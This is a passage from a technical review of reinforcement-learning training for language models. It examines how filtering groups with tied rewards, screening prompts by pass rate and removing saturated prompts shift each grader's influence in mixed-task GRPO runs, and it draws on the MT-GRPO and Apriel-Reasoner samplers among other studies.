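| All wrong, four earn 0.2 for valid format | drop | keep | keep |

Filtering on correctness keeps only groups in which the checker's scores differ, meaning some answers are correct and others are not. If the filter uses total reward instead, nearly every group passes once the reward includes a fine-grained component, because those scores rarely tie. Requiring a minimum standard deviation removes groups with nearly equal rewards, regardless of which grader caused the variation.

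Jia and colleagues filtered prompts by correctness alone, although their reward was finer-grained. Before training the writing model, they used reinforcement learning to train its judge on pairs of texts for which the preferred one was known. A verdict was correct if the judge gave the preferred text the higher score, and they dropped any prompt on which all or none of the verdicts were correct. The drop rate eventually exceeded 95%, and they stopped training early because generating enough usable groups had become too slow. They think the resulting judge is probably suboptimal. A correct verdict earned less than the full reward if the two scores were less than two points apart. A group of correct verdicts with different margins could therefore have unequal rewards and produce a gradient, but the filter discarded it. They don't report how many of the dropped groups were of this kind.

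ORBIT, a method from Wang and colleagues, rewards an answer with the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, with negative points for unsafe or misleading behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that the answers in a group often get identical scores, and they describe a filter that keeps a group if the gap between its highest and lowest reward exceeds a threshold. Their training configuration gives the condition as std(acc) > 0, where "std" is the standard deviation and "acc" normally stands for accuracy. A rubric has no single correct answer, so "acc" is presumably the rubric score. With a threshold of zero, the filter keeps a group even if the only difference is that one answer meets one extra criterion.

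It matters which variable the filter uses because the ORBIT runs also penalise overlong answers. When the answers in a group have equal rubric scores but unequal lengths, the trainer drops the group if "acc" excludes the length penalty. If "acc" includes it, the trainer keeps the group, and the model learns only about length from it. Readers need this detail to know which grader shaped a model, and they can't get it from a phrase such as "variance-aware filtering".

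Wang and colleagues also tried removing criteria that the starting model already met in more than a quarter of its answers. The average range of rewards grew from 2.23 to 4.30 points. They take this as a sign of more informative training, but the inference is weak. A criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every score, so removing it cannot widen the range. The model also scored lower on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, with the reduced set of criteria (18.7) than with all of them (20.2).

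For continuous rewards, exact ties are so rare that a threshold of zero would keep almost every group. Chen, Aida and colleagues (2026), in *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader*, faced this problem with a model that converts images of Japanese documents into structured data. Their reward is a weighted sum:

- 45% for text
- 20% for tables
- 15% for valid element fields
- 10% for the position of each element
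- 5% for formulas
- 5% for pictures

An output that a program cannot parse gets an overall score of zero. Before training, a filter kept a document only if the rewards for a group of sampled outputs had a standard deviation above a floor and a mean between two bounds. About 7,000 of roughly 25,000 documents remained. The bounds on the mean also removed documents, so this fraction is not a retention rate in the earlier sense.

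The standard-deviation floor can admit groups whose scores differ only because one output is invalid. If seven outputs score 0.85 and the eighth is unparseable, the standard deviation is 0.28, although the seven valid outputs are equally good. The group easily passes the floor, but the model learns from it only to produce valid output. Chen and colleagues therefore also record the variance among valid outputs alone. They warn against reusing an old floor after changing the reward. When they improved how the grader matches predicted elements to true ones, the standard deviations fell because part of the earlier variation had been noise. They suggest setting the floor at a percentile of the observed standard deviations.

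Chen and colleagues used only one task, but in a mixed dataset this advice affects how many groups each grader keeps. If all graders share a single absolute floor, a judge that scores from 0 to 10 clears it more easily than the same judge rescaled to 0 to 1, because its scores are spread ten times as widely. A separate percentile for each grader removes that advantage, but it also fixes the share of groups each grader keeps. If the floor removes the lowest 30% of every grader's groups, every grader keeps 70%, regardless of its scores.

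Differences between filters can also distort comparisons between graders. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares a graded rubric reward with a binary control on Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers replaced zero-variance groups in the graded-reward runs but not in the control, because replacing them there would have hidden the stall they wanted to demonstrate. This is a fair way to show the stall, but it means that any difference in final quality reflects both the graded reward and the replacement of zero-variance groups.

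### When correctness ties and another term decides

Extra reward terms for length, format or speed matter little while correctness varies. If half the answers are correct and an unrelated length term has a standard deviation of 0.05, correctness contributes a variance of 0.25 and length contributes 0.0025, about 1% of the total. Once the model solves the problem every time, only the length term varies, so it determines all the differences in reward even though the prompt and reward formula haven't changed. The dataset label hasn't changed either, so a count of retained groups by label would still attribute this group to the answer checker.

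The same prompt can pass through three such phases. When all the model's answers fail, a format term may determine which failures it learns from. When some answers succeed, correctness is the main source of differences in reward, and when all succeed, the main source is length or speed.

Giving the extra term a small weight does not reduce its effect in groups where the main reward is tied. ARBOR multiplies its search-quality score by 0.1 before adding it to the word-overlap reward. If all attempts have the same word overlap, only the search-quality score varies, and standard GRPO cancels the factor of 0.1 when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The weight matters only in groups where word overlap varies too.

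ARBOR's tie-breaker seems to have helped. With Qwen3-8B, ARBOR averaged 61.1% accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 56.9% for GRPO and 56.7% for DAPO, which discards the tied groups. Breaking ties restores a gradient, but whether this improved accuracy depended on the criteria. When Liu and colleagues instead scored attempts against a fixed rubric written for each question, accuracy rose by 1.3 points over GRPO for the 4B model, did not change for the 8B model and fell by 4.1 points for the 14B model.

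Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, describe groups in which only speed makes the rewards differ. They trained a diffusion language model, which fills in several words at once rather than one at a time. Filling in more words per pass through the network makes the model faster but tends to cause more mistakes. For mathematics, they used groups of 32 answers and a reward that combined +1 or −1 for correctness with a term for the average number of tokens per pass.

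Hu and colleagues identify two problems. When all the answers in a group are correct, their scores differ only by speed, and because speed takes discrete values, many groups end up with identical scores. When all the answers are wrong, scores still depend on speed, so the model learns to produce wrong answers faster. Their filter keeps a group only if its answers differ enough in speed and at least one is correct. This removes groups that reward fast wrong answers but keeps all-correct groups with enough variation in speed, which DAPO's filter would drop. The model is therefore still trained for speed on problems it has solved, as intended. The filter would also discard a group with both right and wrong answers if their speeds were nearly equal.

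On GSM8K, the school mathematics set, the starting model solved 88.9% of problems at 2.85 tokens per pass. The full method solved 90.3% at 5.58 tokens per pass. Without the filter, the trained model solved 87.2% at 5.27, making it faster but less accurate than the starting model. This fits the explanation that speed overrode correctness. But the ablation removes both filter conditions together, so it's unclear whether the gain came from excluding all-wrong groups or from requiring a spread in speed.

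Two other parts of the method affect the balance between the graders. Hu and colleagues normalise correctness and speed separately within each group before adding them, so the two have the same standard deviation whenever both vary, whatever their original scales. Speed keeps that standard deviation when every answer in the group gets the same correctness score. They also add a term that directly raises the probability of every correct answer, independently of the advantages, so the answer checker still influences the model when all 32 answers in a group are correct. Removing this term reduced accuracy from 90.3% to 80.7%, the largest loss in their tests.

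## How do filtering before training and saturation during it move the mix?

The three-grader example kept the dataset fixed, but developers often shrink it before training by testing every prompt on a model and deleting those that look too easy or too hard. This changes the nominal mix. Once training starts, the model's pass rates change, which changes each grader's retention.

### Screening prompts by pass rate

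In a pass-rate screen, a model writes K answers to each candidate prompt, the prompt's grader scores them, and the developers keep the prompt only if the scores meet a condition. The simplest condition is that at least two scores differ. With a right-or-wrong grader, a prompt with pass rate p is then kept with probability 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K, which is the retention formula with K in place of G.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report*, applied this condition to the training data of a four-billion-parameter model that takes text, images, video and audio. They drew four answers per prompt from a fixed version of the model and removed every prompt whose answers all received the same reward. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the last two are estimates based on them:

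| Category | Prompts removed | GPU-hours saved | Share of compute before | Share of compute after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 73.99% | 1,239 | 39% | 28% |
| Image-text perception | 44.15% | 416 | 22% | 34% |
| Video perception | 69.79% | 530 | 18% | 15% |
| Multimodal perception | 57.69% | 502 | 20% | 24% |

The removal rates are reported without prompt counts, so they aren't enough to calculate the mix of prompts before and after the screen. The GPU-hours saved allow a rough estimate of the mix by computing time. If the removed and kept prompts in a category take the same computing time, mathematics would have taken about 1,675 GPU-hours without the screen (the 1,239 saved divided by the removal rate of 0.7399) and 436 with it. If the four categories had instead started with equal numbers of prompts, mathematics would make up 17% of the prompts left after the screen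 and image-text perception 36%. Both estimates cover the whole run. The mix in a single batch differs because the model trains on mathematics first, then on images and video, and on mixed inputs last.

These figures give little evidence of a shift between grader types, because most of the graders compare an answer with a stored one. For mathematical answers, a checker tests for equivalence with a reference and falls back on comparing the text. In the other categories, multiple-choice answers must match the correct option exactly, and free-form answers go to matching rules that sometimes give partial credit. The screen therefore mainly moved weight between categories within one broad grader type.

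The graders may still explain part of the difference in removal rates. Partial credit and guessing both make ties rarer. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a screen that samples four answers per question keeps 68% of such questions. It keeps almost no mathematics problems that are far beyond the model. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, since video perception lost almost as many prompts as mathematics. The removal rates also don't separate prompts that the model always solved from prompts that it never solved. That distinction matters because training can later make the unsolved prompts useful.

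Screening each prompt with four answers is imprecise, because a prompt the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails can still get four equal scores by chance. The probability is 12.5% for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 and 66% for one with a pass rate of 0.9. The screen then removes the prompt for the whole run, whereas a tie during training removes it for only one step.

Screening and training also filter the same prompts twice. In groups of eight, a prompt that the model solves half the time is 2.9 times as likely to give an untied group as one that it solves 95% of the time. If both prompts must first survive a screen of four answers, the ratio grows to about 14. Screening out prompts with a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1 changes the dataset counts but not the effective mix at the start of training, because their groups would have tied anyway.

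### Different screens for different tasks

A mixed dataset often gets a separate screen for each kind of task, and then the survival rates are not comparable. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained agents that answer questions with the help of a search engine, a web browser and a Python tool. The data for their first version changed as follows:

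| Stage | Web questions | Mathematics, science and tables | Web share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 288,173 | 152,660 | 65% |
| After screening | 124,596 | 110,086 | 53% |
| After a manual cut | about 41,100 | 110,086 | 27% |

For mathematics, science and tables, Deng and colleagues had the model attempt each question up to sixteen times before reinforcement learning, and kept the questions with between one and fifteen successes. A screen like this can stop early, since a question qualifies once the model has one success and one failure.

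Each attempt at a web question involves many searches, so the developers had a larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, answer each question 32 times from memory. They kept the questions it got right less than 30% of the time. This rule removes questions that need no search, but it has no lower limit, so questions that the agent never gets right, even with search, stay in the dataset. The 43% of web questions that were kept therefore does not estimate how many web groups would have unequal scores in training.

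Deng and colleagues then cut the web questions to a third because they worried that such a large set would bias training. This lowered the web share by 26 percentage points, about twice as much as the screen had. For their second version, they fixed the proportions at one web question for every three older non-web questions and one for every newer non-web question. Web questions then made up 37% of the 20,701 prompts. With fixed proportions, the screens no longer determine the split between web and non-web questions, but they can still change the balance of mathematics, science and tables within the non-web part.

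None of this changed the nominal mix of grader types, because model judges score the answers in every category. The web domain's share fell from 65% to 27%, but the judges' share stayed at 100%.

The screen for the non-web questions counted correct answers, but the training reward also depends on format. A correct answer gets 1 if the attempt has the required structure and 0.8 if it doesn't. A wrong answer gets 0.2, 0.1 or 0, depending on its structure and whether a program can extract a final answer. When all attempts at a hard web question fail, the format check can still give them different rewards, but the judge contributes nothing to that update. Such groups are probably common among web questions because the web screen had no lower limit, but this is an inference from the rule.

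Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, filtered a pool of 14,399 command-line tasks, each with tests that check the result. First, GPT-5.4 read each task's instructions, tests and set-up files without running them, and judged about 36% of the tasks to be sound. Most of the rejected tasks had tests that were too weak or didn't fit the instructions, so this step mainly removed tasks with faulty graders. GPT-5.4 then attempted each sound task twice, and the researchers removed those it failed both times. This second step removed roughly a third of the sound tasks, leaving about 3,500.

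Every task in the pool has the same grader type, so this screen could change only the balance of domains. It removed tasks only for being too hard, so it kept those that the agent in training always solves. It also kept many that the agent can't yet solve, because GPT-5.4 is far stronger than the eight-billion-parameter agent. "Difficulty filtering" can thus mean removing only the easiest tasks (as for the web questions), only the hardest (as here), or both (as in OmniFysics).

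### How retention changes as the model improves

Filtering before training measures how hard prompts are for a model that starts changing with the first update. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) report two runs that taught models to call tools, such as a weather service or a calendar. For the single-turn run, they reduced 63,000 examples to 2,300, partly by removing those that were too easy or too hard for a model. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the remaining examples, still only about 20% of prompts produced rewards that varied across attempts. The rate was similar for Qwen3-4B, trained on 2,600 examples from longer conversations.

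The share of tied groups was already large early in training, which is surprising because the problems had been screened for difficulty. Screening with a different model or different sampling settings would explain this, as would a few early updates that quickly taught the model the format of a tool call. The share also changed during training, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a single screen before training is unreliable.

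Their measurements suggest why tool calls tie so often. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's word probabilities are, stayed much lower for the tool call than for the reasoning before it. If a grader scores only the tool call, eight different lines of reasoning may end in the same call and earn the same reward. This would apply to any grader that scores a short, constrained part of the answer, though they did not compare graders.

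*DAPO* used 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the share of fully solved prompts kept rising. Yu and colleagues conclude that each batch therefore had fewer and fewer useful prompts, which made the gradient noisier.

Groups also tie when every answer is wrong. As a weak model improves, some of its all-wrong groups become mixed and some mixed groups become all-correct. The number of useful groups falls only if more groups become all-correct than become mixed. Improvement raises a prompt's retention at a pass rate of 0.05 and lowers it at 0.95. On a hard dataset, retention should therefore rise first and fall later.

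Model size matters for the same reason. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, trained Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same set of math problems with a right-or-wrong checker. They discarded tied groups, and the fraction discarded depended on the model's size and shifted within a run as the model's solve rates changed. For the largest model, about 1,000 answers per step remained.

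On the same training prompts, smaller models probably lose more groups because all answers are wrong, and larger models lose more because all are right. After plain GRPO training, the three models solved 53%, 68% and 83% of MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style problems, from smallest to largest. These scores suggest this pattern but don't measure it. If it holds, a dataset balanced for a small model will have a different effective mix when a larger model trains on it. The larger model will be able to solve some graders' tasks that the small one couldn't, and other graders' tasks will be too easy for it.

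Yoo and colleagues also reuse old answers, which slightly delays the effect of saturation. Their trainer stores individual answers from untied groups for up to ten steps and adds one stored answer to each batch for every two new ones. It gives priority to answers with large advantages, such as the only wrong answer among eight. In a mixed dataset, a grader whose tasks had just become easy would keep some influence through its stored answers, but for no more than ten steps.

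Another remedy is to repeat the screen during training. Deng and colleagues trained their second model for 160 steps, then used the partly trained model to screen further data for the last 40 steps. This matches the new prompts to the model's current skill. Screening again can also change the mix again, unless the developers reapply their fixed proportions.

### Removing mastered prompts for good

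Some trainers stop using a prompt once the model answers it correctly almost every time. ScaleRL, the recipe from Khatri and colleagues, removes a prompt for the rest of the run when its pass rate reaches 0.9. This avoids generating more answers that would probably all be right.

The rule also discards useful groups, since 57% of groups of eight still have nonzero variance at a pass rate of 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 would discard more of them, because the share at that pass rate is 83%.

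Luck makes the rule harsher than its threshold suggests, because a prompt removed by luck can't return the same way. Suppose the trainer estimates the pass rate from one group of sixteen answers and removes the prompt if at least fifteen are correct. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.8 would meet that condition 14% of the time. If its pass rate stayed the same, it would more likely than not be removed within five passes through the dataset.

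A permanent rule differs from a per-step filter mainly when the model forgets. In the later state of the three-grader example, the model solves 95% of the mathematics problems, and the answer checker still supplies 25% of retained groups. If a permanent rule had removed all the mathematics problems, the checker's share would be zero, and code and writing would divide the updates 60 to 40. If training on code and writing then pushed the mathematics pass rate back down to 0.5, a per-step filter would readmit the mathematics groups, and the checker's share would return to 50%. Under the permanent rule, its share would stay at zero, and it could not detect the loss because it would have no prompts to score.

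Such losses do occur between stages of training. OmniFysics's score on OmniBench, a test of combined image and audio understanding, fell by about 12.7 points during a stage that rewarded correct answers on mathematics, images, video and mixed inputs. A later stage with more detailed rewards for physical perception raised the score above its starting level. These benchmark scores show that a skill can decline while reinforcement learning improves others, but they don't show how many training prompts the model forgot.

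Liu, Qian and colleagues use a more cautious rule for tool calls. Before each pass through the dataset, their trainer skips prompts whose answers were all correct in each of the previous k passes, where k is one or two. To justify this, they measured how often a prompt whose answers were all correct in one pass had all correct answers again in the next. During most of training, the probability was above 0.8 for single-turn tasks and above 0.9 for longer conversations.

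The model may have been close to mastering many of the remaining 10% to 20% of prompts all along, rather than having mastered and then forgotten them. A prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.97 has a 22% chance of at least one wrong answer in a group of eight. A per-step filter would still use the groups with these occasional failures.

Liu and colleagues also leave it unclear whether this rule excludes prompts temporarily or permanently. They describe the skipped prompts as temporarily excluded, but their formula selects each pass's prompts from those active in the previous pass, so a prompt that leaves can never come back. The two versions may produce similar models when there is only one task, but in a mixed dataset, a saturated grader can regain its influence only if the exclusion is temporary.

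The published speed-ups don't settle the question. Training reached comparable performance 1.7 times as fast on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast on longer conversations, but these runs combined the rule with a second change, which updates the model on only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group. Each comparison also covered only one kind of task, so it couldn't show a loss of balance between graders.

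### Which tasks leave first?

If all tasks improve, the easy ones should leave the effective mix first and the hard ones should enter later. A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Take three tasks with equal numbers of prompts and right-or-wrong graders, whose pass rates start at 73%, 27% and 2%. Assume that training multiplies the odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p), by the same factor for every task. From each row of the table to the next, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4:

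| Pass rates (easy, medium, hard) | Easy share | Medium share | Hard share | Groups retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73%, 27%, 2% | 47% | 47% | 7% | 66% |
| 95%, 73%, 12% | 17% | 49% | 34% | 63% |
| 99.3%, 95%, 50% | 4% | 24% | 73% | 46% |
| 99.9%, 99.3%, 88% | 1% | 8% | 91% | 23% |

Shares are calculated over retained groups of eight. Between the first two rows, total retention hardly changes, but the easy task's share falls by almost two thirds and the hard task's share grows about fivefold. A developer who watched only the overall rate of tied groups would miss this shift.

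In real runs, tasks don't improve at the same rate. Yao and colleagues tested their agent on about 300 held-out terminal tasks, divided into eight skill groups. Reinforcement learning raised the overall solve rate from 32% to 54%. The solve rate rose from 28% to 69% on tasks involving graphs, but only from 34% to 43% on build tasks. Test suites score both groups, so tasks with the same type of grader can saturate at different times.

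Tasks can also become easier for the model without being used in training. When Yao and colleagues trained only on debugging and systems tasks, the solve rate still rose from 28% to 53% on graph tasks and from 22% to 47% on security tasks. These numbers are rough, since each group had about forty test tasks on average, but they suggest that training on some graders' prompts can make another grader's prompts useful or saturated. This is another reason to be careful about removing prompts permanently, and about screening out prompts because the starting model never solves them.

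None of these runs has published figures for retention over time by grader type. The measurements cover the categories that a screen removed, the rising number of solved mathematics problems, the tied prompts in tool calling and the solve rates of terminal tasks. The claim that answer checkers lose share first in a mixed run is an inference, and it assumes that their tasks are the easier ones. That is plausible when school mathematics is mixed with long programming tasks. If olympiad problems were mixed with short programming exercises, the test suites would probably lose share first. A reward model or a judge that spreads its scores should lose little, because its groups rarely tie, however skilled the policy is.

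Answer length can add to the shift, because hard tasks often need longer answers and some trainers give longer answers more weight. The original GRPO formula first averages within each answer, so a long answer counts as much as a short one. *DAPO* averages over all tokens in the group at once, so longer answers count more. If that weighting extends across the whole batch and the hard task's answers are three times as long as the others, the hard task's share in the third row of the table rises from 73% of groups to 89% of tokens.

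## What happened in training runs that mixed several tasks?

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, trained one model on several tasks at once and compared each task's planned share of the batch with its share after the trainer dropped tied groups. *Apriel-Reasoner* tracked another cause of drift from the planned mix, which is that the model finishes its answers sooner on some tasks than on others. Each team also built a sampler to restore the planned mix. All their rewards come from checking answers against known solutions, tests or constraints, so applying their results to model judges or reward models is an inference.

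### ARC's missing groups

In their first experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter base model, on three puzzle tasks of medium difficulty. The first was Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Lian also used. In the second, Zebra puzzles, the model uses written clues to match properties to several people or objects. In the third, a text version of ARC, the model sees three examples of a hidden rule and applies it to a new string. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and any other answer earned 0.

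The tasks tied at different rates. Ramesh and colleagues plot these rates over training and report that ARC's was substantially higher than Zebra's, without giving numbers. Their measurements of sampling weight and batch share allow a rough estimate of how often ARC's groups survived filtering compared with those of the other two tasks. In one run, the trainer gave ARC about 80% of the sampling weight on average, but ARC supplied only about 45% of the groups left after filtering. By the share formula, its groups survived about a fifth as often as the others. In another run, ARC had 63% of the weight and 36% of the batch, so its groups survived about a third as often. Both estimates use averages over a whole run, during which the weights and tie rates changed.

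ARC lost this much even though each group had 72 answers. If a problem has a 5% pass rate, all 72 answers get the same grade only 2.5% of the time. At a 1% pass rate, this happens about half the time. Many ARC problems must therefore have had pass rates below about 1% or above 99%.

The task that lost share here was a hard one, whereas in the three-grader example it was the one the model had nearly mastered. Countdown stayed over-represented in DAPO's batches even after the model had become good at it. This is possible because the groups are large. If the model solves a Countdown problem 95% of the time, 97.5% of groups of 72 will still be untied.

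Ramesh and colleagues conclude that DAPO's refilling is not enough for mixed training, even if the trainer gives the weak task more weight.

### A sampler that counts after the filter

Their remedy is a ratio-preserving sampler, which sets a target for each task in untied groups and keeps generating until it meets the targets or runs out of attempts. At each training step it works as follows:

1. The sampler divides the places in the batch among the tasks at random, according to the planned shares. This gives each task a target number of untied groups.
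2. It multiplies each task's sampling weight by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is a running estimate of the fraction of the task's groups that tie. It caps this factor at 5.
3. It draws three times as many prompts as the batch needs. The model answers them, and the trainer discards the tied groups.
4. If any task is below its target, the sampler draws more prompts from the tasks that fell short. It allows up to ten such rounds in the first experiment and two in the second.
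5. If it has more untied groups than the batch needs, it keeps each task's groups up to the target and fills any remaining places at random from the surplus.

Since 1 − ρ is the task's retention rate, the factor in step 2 exactly offsets the filter unless the cap applies. The cap applies when retention falls below 20%, and the extra rounds must then make up the difference. If they don't, the trainer either fills the empty places with surplus groups from other tasks or uses a smaller batch, and the mix drifts again in both cases. This was not a serious problem in the first experiment, where Ramesh and colleagues planned equal shares and each task stayed close to a third of the batch throughout training.

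In the later state of the three-grader example, holding the nominal mix would require these numbers for a batch of 512:

| | Maths | Code | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups wanted in the batch | 256 | 154 | 102 | 512 |
| Retention | 0.337 | 0.992 | 0.98 | |
| Groups to generate | 760 | 155 | 104 | 1,019 |
| Share of sampling | 75% | 15% | 10% | 100% |

To hold the mix at 50/30/20, the model must generate 1.99 groups for each one the trainer keeps. That is about a third more than the 1.51 it needs when the trainer refills the batch without regard to the mix. In general, if each grader has share w and retention ā, holding the shares takes the sum of w/ā groups per kept group, and ignoring them takes 1 divided by the sum of w × ā. By Jensen's inequality, the first number is never smaller than the second, and they are equal only if every grader has the same retention.

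The difference grows quickly as a task approaches saturation. If the model solved 99% of the mathematics problems instead of 95%, keeping the mix fixed would require generating 7.0 groups for each one kept, compared with 1.9 without the correction. Most of the compute would go to generating correct answers that the trainer discards.

A grader's influence can differ from its share of the groups even when the sampler fixes that share, because nearly solved problems produce smaller advantages. If the groups were split 50/30/20 among the three graders, their shares of influence, measured by advantages divided by σ, would be about 45/36/19. If the trainer didn't divide by σ and rescaled the judge's scores to between 0 and 1, the shares would be about 46/50/4. The sampler restores most of the answer checker's share under either measure, but it doesn't correct a mismatch in reward scales.

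The extra groups may also add little to training. In the example, 83% of the retained mathematics groups have exactly one wrong answer out of eight, so the trainer samples 760 groups mainly to correct occasional mistakes. If a task's ties come from groups in which every answer fails, its retained groups contain rare successes, which may be more useful. The sampler uses only the tie rate, so it oversamples both kinds of task equally when they have the same tie rate.

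### Choosing the shares during training

The full method, MT-GRPO, also changes the planned shares as training proceeds. The GRPO objective is a poor guide for this, since it can be zero both for a task the model always solves and for one it always fails. Ramesh and colleagues use a combined signal for each task instead:

signal = improvement + λ × average reward.

Improvement is the change in the task's GRPO objective from one step to the next, and λ sets how much the reward level matters. The trainer raises a task's weight when its signal is below the weighted average and lowers it when the signal is above. If the answers within each of a task's groups all get the same reward, the improvement term is zero whether the answers are all right or all wrong, so only the reward term distinguishes the two cases.

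When the task weights depended on reward alone, nearly all the weight jumped to whichever task was performing worst at the time, and Countdown received almost none for most of the run. The improvement term prevents this by moving weight toward tasks that have stopped improving, even if they are not performing worst.

This part of the method would be harder to apply to a mixture of grader types. Average rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 are comparable when both count correct answers, but not when one comes from an answer checker and the other from a judge or a reward model. A judge that scores from 0 to 10 would make its task look nearly solved next to a task scored from 0 to 1, and the trainer would reduce the judged task's weight. The sampler doesn't have this problem because it only checks whether all the rewards in a group are equal.

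### How much did the sampler help?

Ramesh and colleagues compared MT-GRPO with plain GRPO and DAPO, both with equal sampling of tasks, and with versions of each that used SEC, a curriculum that favours tasks with large advantages. Their main measure is the accuracy on the worst task, since a good average can hide a task that the model never learned. They trained for 720 steps and also tested each half of their method separately:

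| Method | Worst task | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| Changing shares, no ratio-preserving sampler | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Ratio-preserving sampler, equal shares | 54.6% | 68.9% |
| Both, λ = 0.25 | 58.8% | above DAPO |

The closest test of holding the mix fixed is the comparison between DAPO and the sampler with equal shares. Both drop tied groups and plan equal shares, but only the sampler enforces those shares after filtering. Enforcing them raised the worst task's score by 2.0 points and the average by 3.7. In a second comparison, Ramesh and colleagues removed the ratio constraint from the full method but kept filtering and resampling, and ARC's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.4%. ARC's assigned weight rose from 43% to 63% in that run because the trainer kept adding weight to a task that was doing badly, but its share of the batch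 still fell from 43% to 36%.

These differences are in the same direction, but they are small. Each task had 200 test problems, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. The gap between GRPO and DAPO on the worst task is 22 points, far more than the ratio constraint added. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore seems to come from DAPO's changes, which include refilling the batch, rather than from controlling the mix within it. The changing shares and the sampler also depend on each other. Changing the shares without the sampler lowered average accuracy by eight points, while adding the changing shares to the sampler raised accuracy on the worst task by a further 4.2 points.

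The second experiment used nine tasks, made from easy, medium and hard versions of the same puzzles, with groups of eight. With λ = 1.2, accuracy on the worst task was 46.3%, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Raising λ improved accuracy on the worst task, the hard Zebra puzzles, but lowered the average. With small λ, the model did better than DAPO on hard tasks and worse on easy ones.

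The first of these experiments kept a group only if it had both correct and incorrect answers. The second, which had nine tasks, kept any group whose rewards differed, to save computation. The sampler may therefore have met a hard task's target partly with groups in which every answer was wrong and the rewards differed only because of format. How often this happened is unknown.

In their third experiment, Ramesh and colleagues moved to seven-billion-parameter models and trained them for 150 steps. Qwen2.5-7B trained on a mix of MATH problems, ARC puzzles, and chemistry and physics questions from the SciKnowEval dataset. Its worst-task accuracy was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO, 33.1% with MT-GRPO at λ = 0.05, and 37.6% with MT-GRPO at λ = 0.2. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct trained on SciKnowEval's biology, chemistry, physics and materials science questions. On this mix, MT-GRPO reached 45.8% on the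 worst domain and beat every baseline, even though the comparison used each method's best step, which favoured several baselines that peaked and then declined. The ablation covers only the puzzle experiments, so it is unclear how much the sampler contributed to these gains.

Training on the tasks one after another avoids competition within a batch. Ramesh and colleagues tried this in two orders, giving each puzzle family 240 steps in turn. But accuracy on earlier puzzles fell once training moved on, by an amount that depended on the order. Both orders did worse than MT-GRPO on the worst task.

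### The measured cost

On two H200 GPUs, an MT-GRPO step took 727 seconds on average and a DAPO step took 659, so the ratio constraint added about 10% to the step time. MT-GRPO's resampling rose to about two rounds per step as more groups had zero variance, while DAPO always needed one pass.

This 10% overhead is lower than the theoretical overhead in the three-grader example because the sampler always starts by drawing three times the batch. In the example, it would generate 1,536 groups when 1,019 would be enough. All three graders would normally meet their targets in that first pass, so the constraint would add no overhead compared with a DAPO trainer that oversampled equally. The oversampling itself adds a lot of time. By comparison, plain GRPO took about 400 seconds per step (80 hours for 720 steps).

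Ramesh and colleagues therefore also compared the methods after equal time. GRPO, DAPO and MT-GRPO with λ = 0.2 had these results:

| Method | Worst task after 80 hours | Average after 80 hours | Time to reach 50% on the worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 53.7% | not reached |
| DAPO | 43.2% | 59.4% | 98.0 hours |
| MT-GRPO | 53.6% | 60.6% | 38.6 hours |

MT-GRPO's advantage comes from the sampler and the changing shares together, and no timed run separates their effects. The advantage does not come from using more computation, because MT-GRPO completed only about 400 steps in the 80 hours.

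Keeping the task mix fixed can also use up a task's prompts. The sampler draws at least 96 prompts per step in the first experiment, or about 69,000 over the run. The paper gives two training-set sizes for each difficulty level, 10,000 and 1,000. If half of the prompts drawn were ARC problems, the run would go through a set of 10,000 about 3.5 times and a set of 1,000 about 35 times. With the smaller set, the model might memorise some of the problems, which would produce more ties and require still more sampling.

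### When short answers arrive first

*Apriel-Reasoner* describes a larger model, with 15 billion parameters, trained on five domains with different checkers. Its developers at ServiceNow set a target for each domain's share of the completed answers:

| Domain | Training problems | What earns the reward | Target | Share by step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 129,000 | Final answer matches exactly | 40% | 40.05% |
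| Code | about 24,000 | Program passes every test | 25% | 25.01% |
| Logic puzzles | about 12,000 | A separate program for each of 29 puzzle types accepts the answer | 15% | 14.98% |
| Instruction following | about 95,000 | Fraction of constraints met | 10% | 9.99% |
| Function calling | about 4,000 | Right function name and valid arguments | 10% | 9.96% |

The system generates answers and updates the model at the same time, without waiting for every answer in a batch. Domains with short answers and fast checkers therefore deliver results first. In the first logged window of 2,928 answers, function calling made up 20.5% of the completed answers, twice its target. Logic puzzles made up 5.7%, against a target of 15%. Filtering out groups with equal scores did not cause this skew, because the developers counted the answers before they filtered any groups.

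Their adaptive sampler compares each domain's target with its share of all answers completed so far. Once the system has collected 50 answers, it multiplies the domain's target weight by

α = target share / completed share,

with α limited to between 0.1 and 10, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With the shares from the first window, α is 0.49 for function calling and 2.6 for logic. The sampler would then pick logic puzzles about eight times as often as function calls, instead of 1.5 times as often. Some of this correction may already have taken place within the first window, so the skew without any correction could have been larger.

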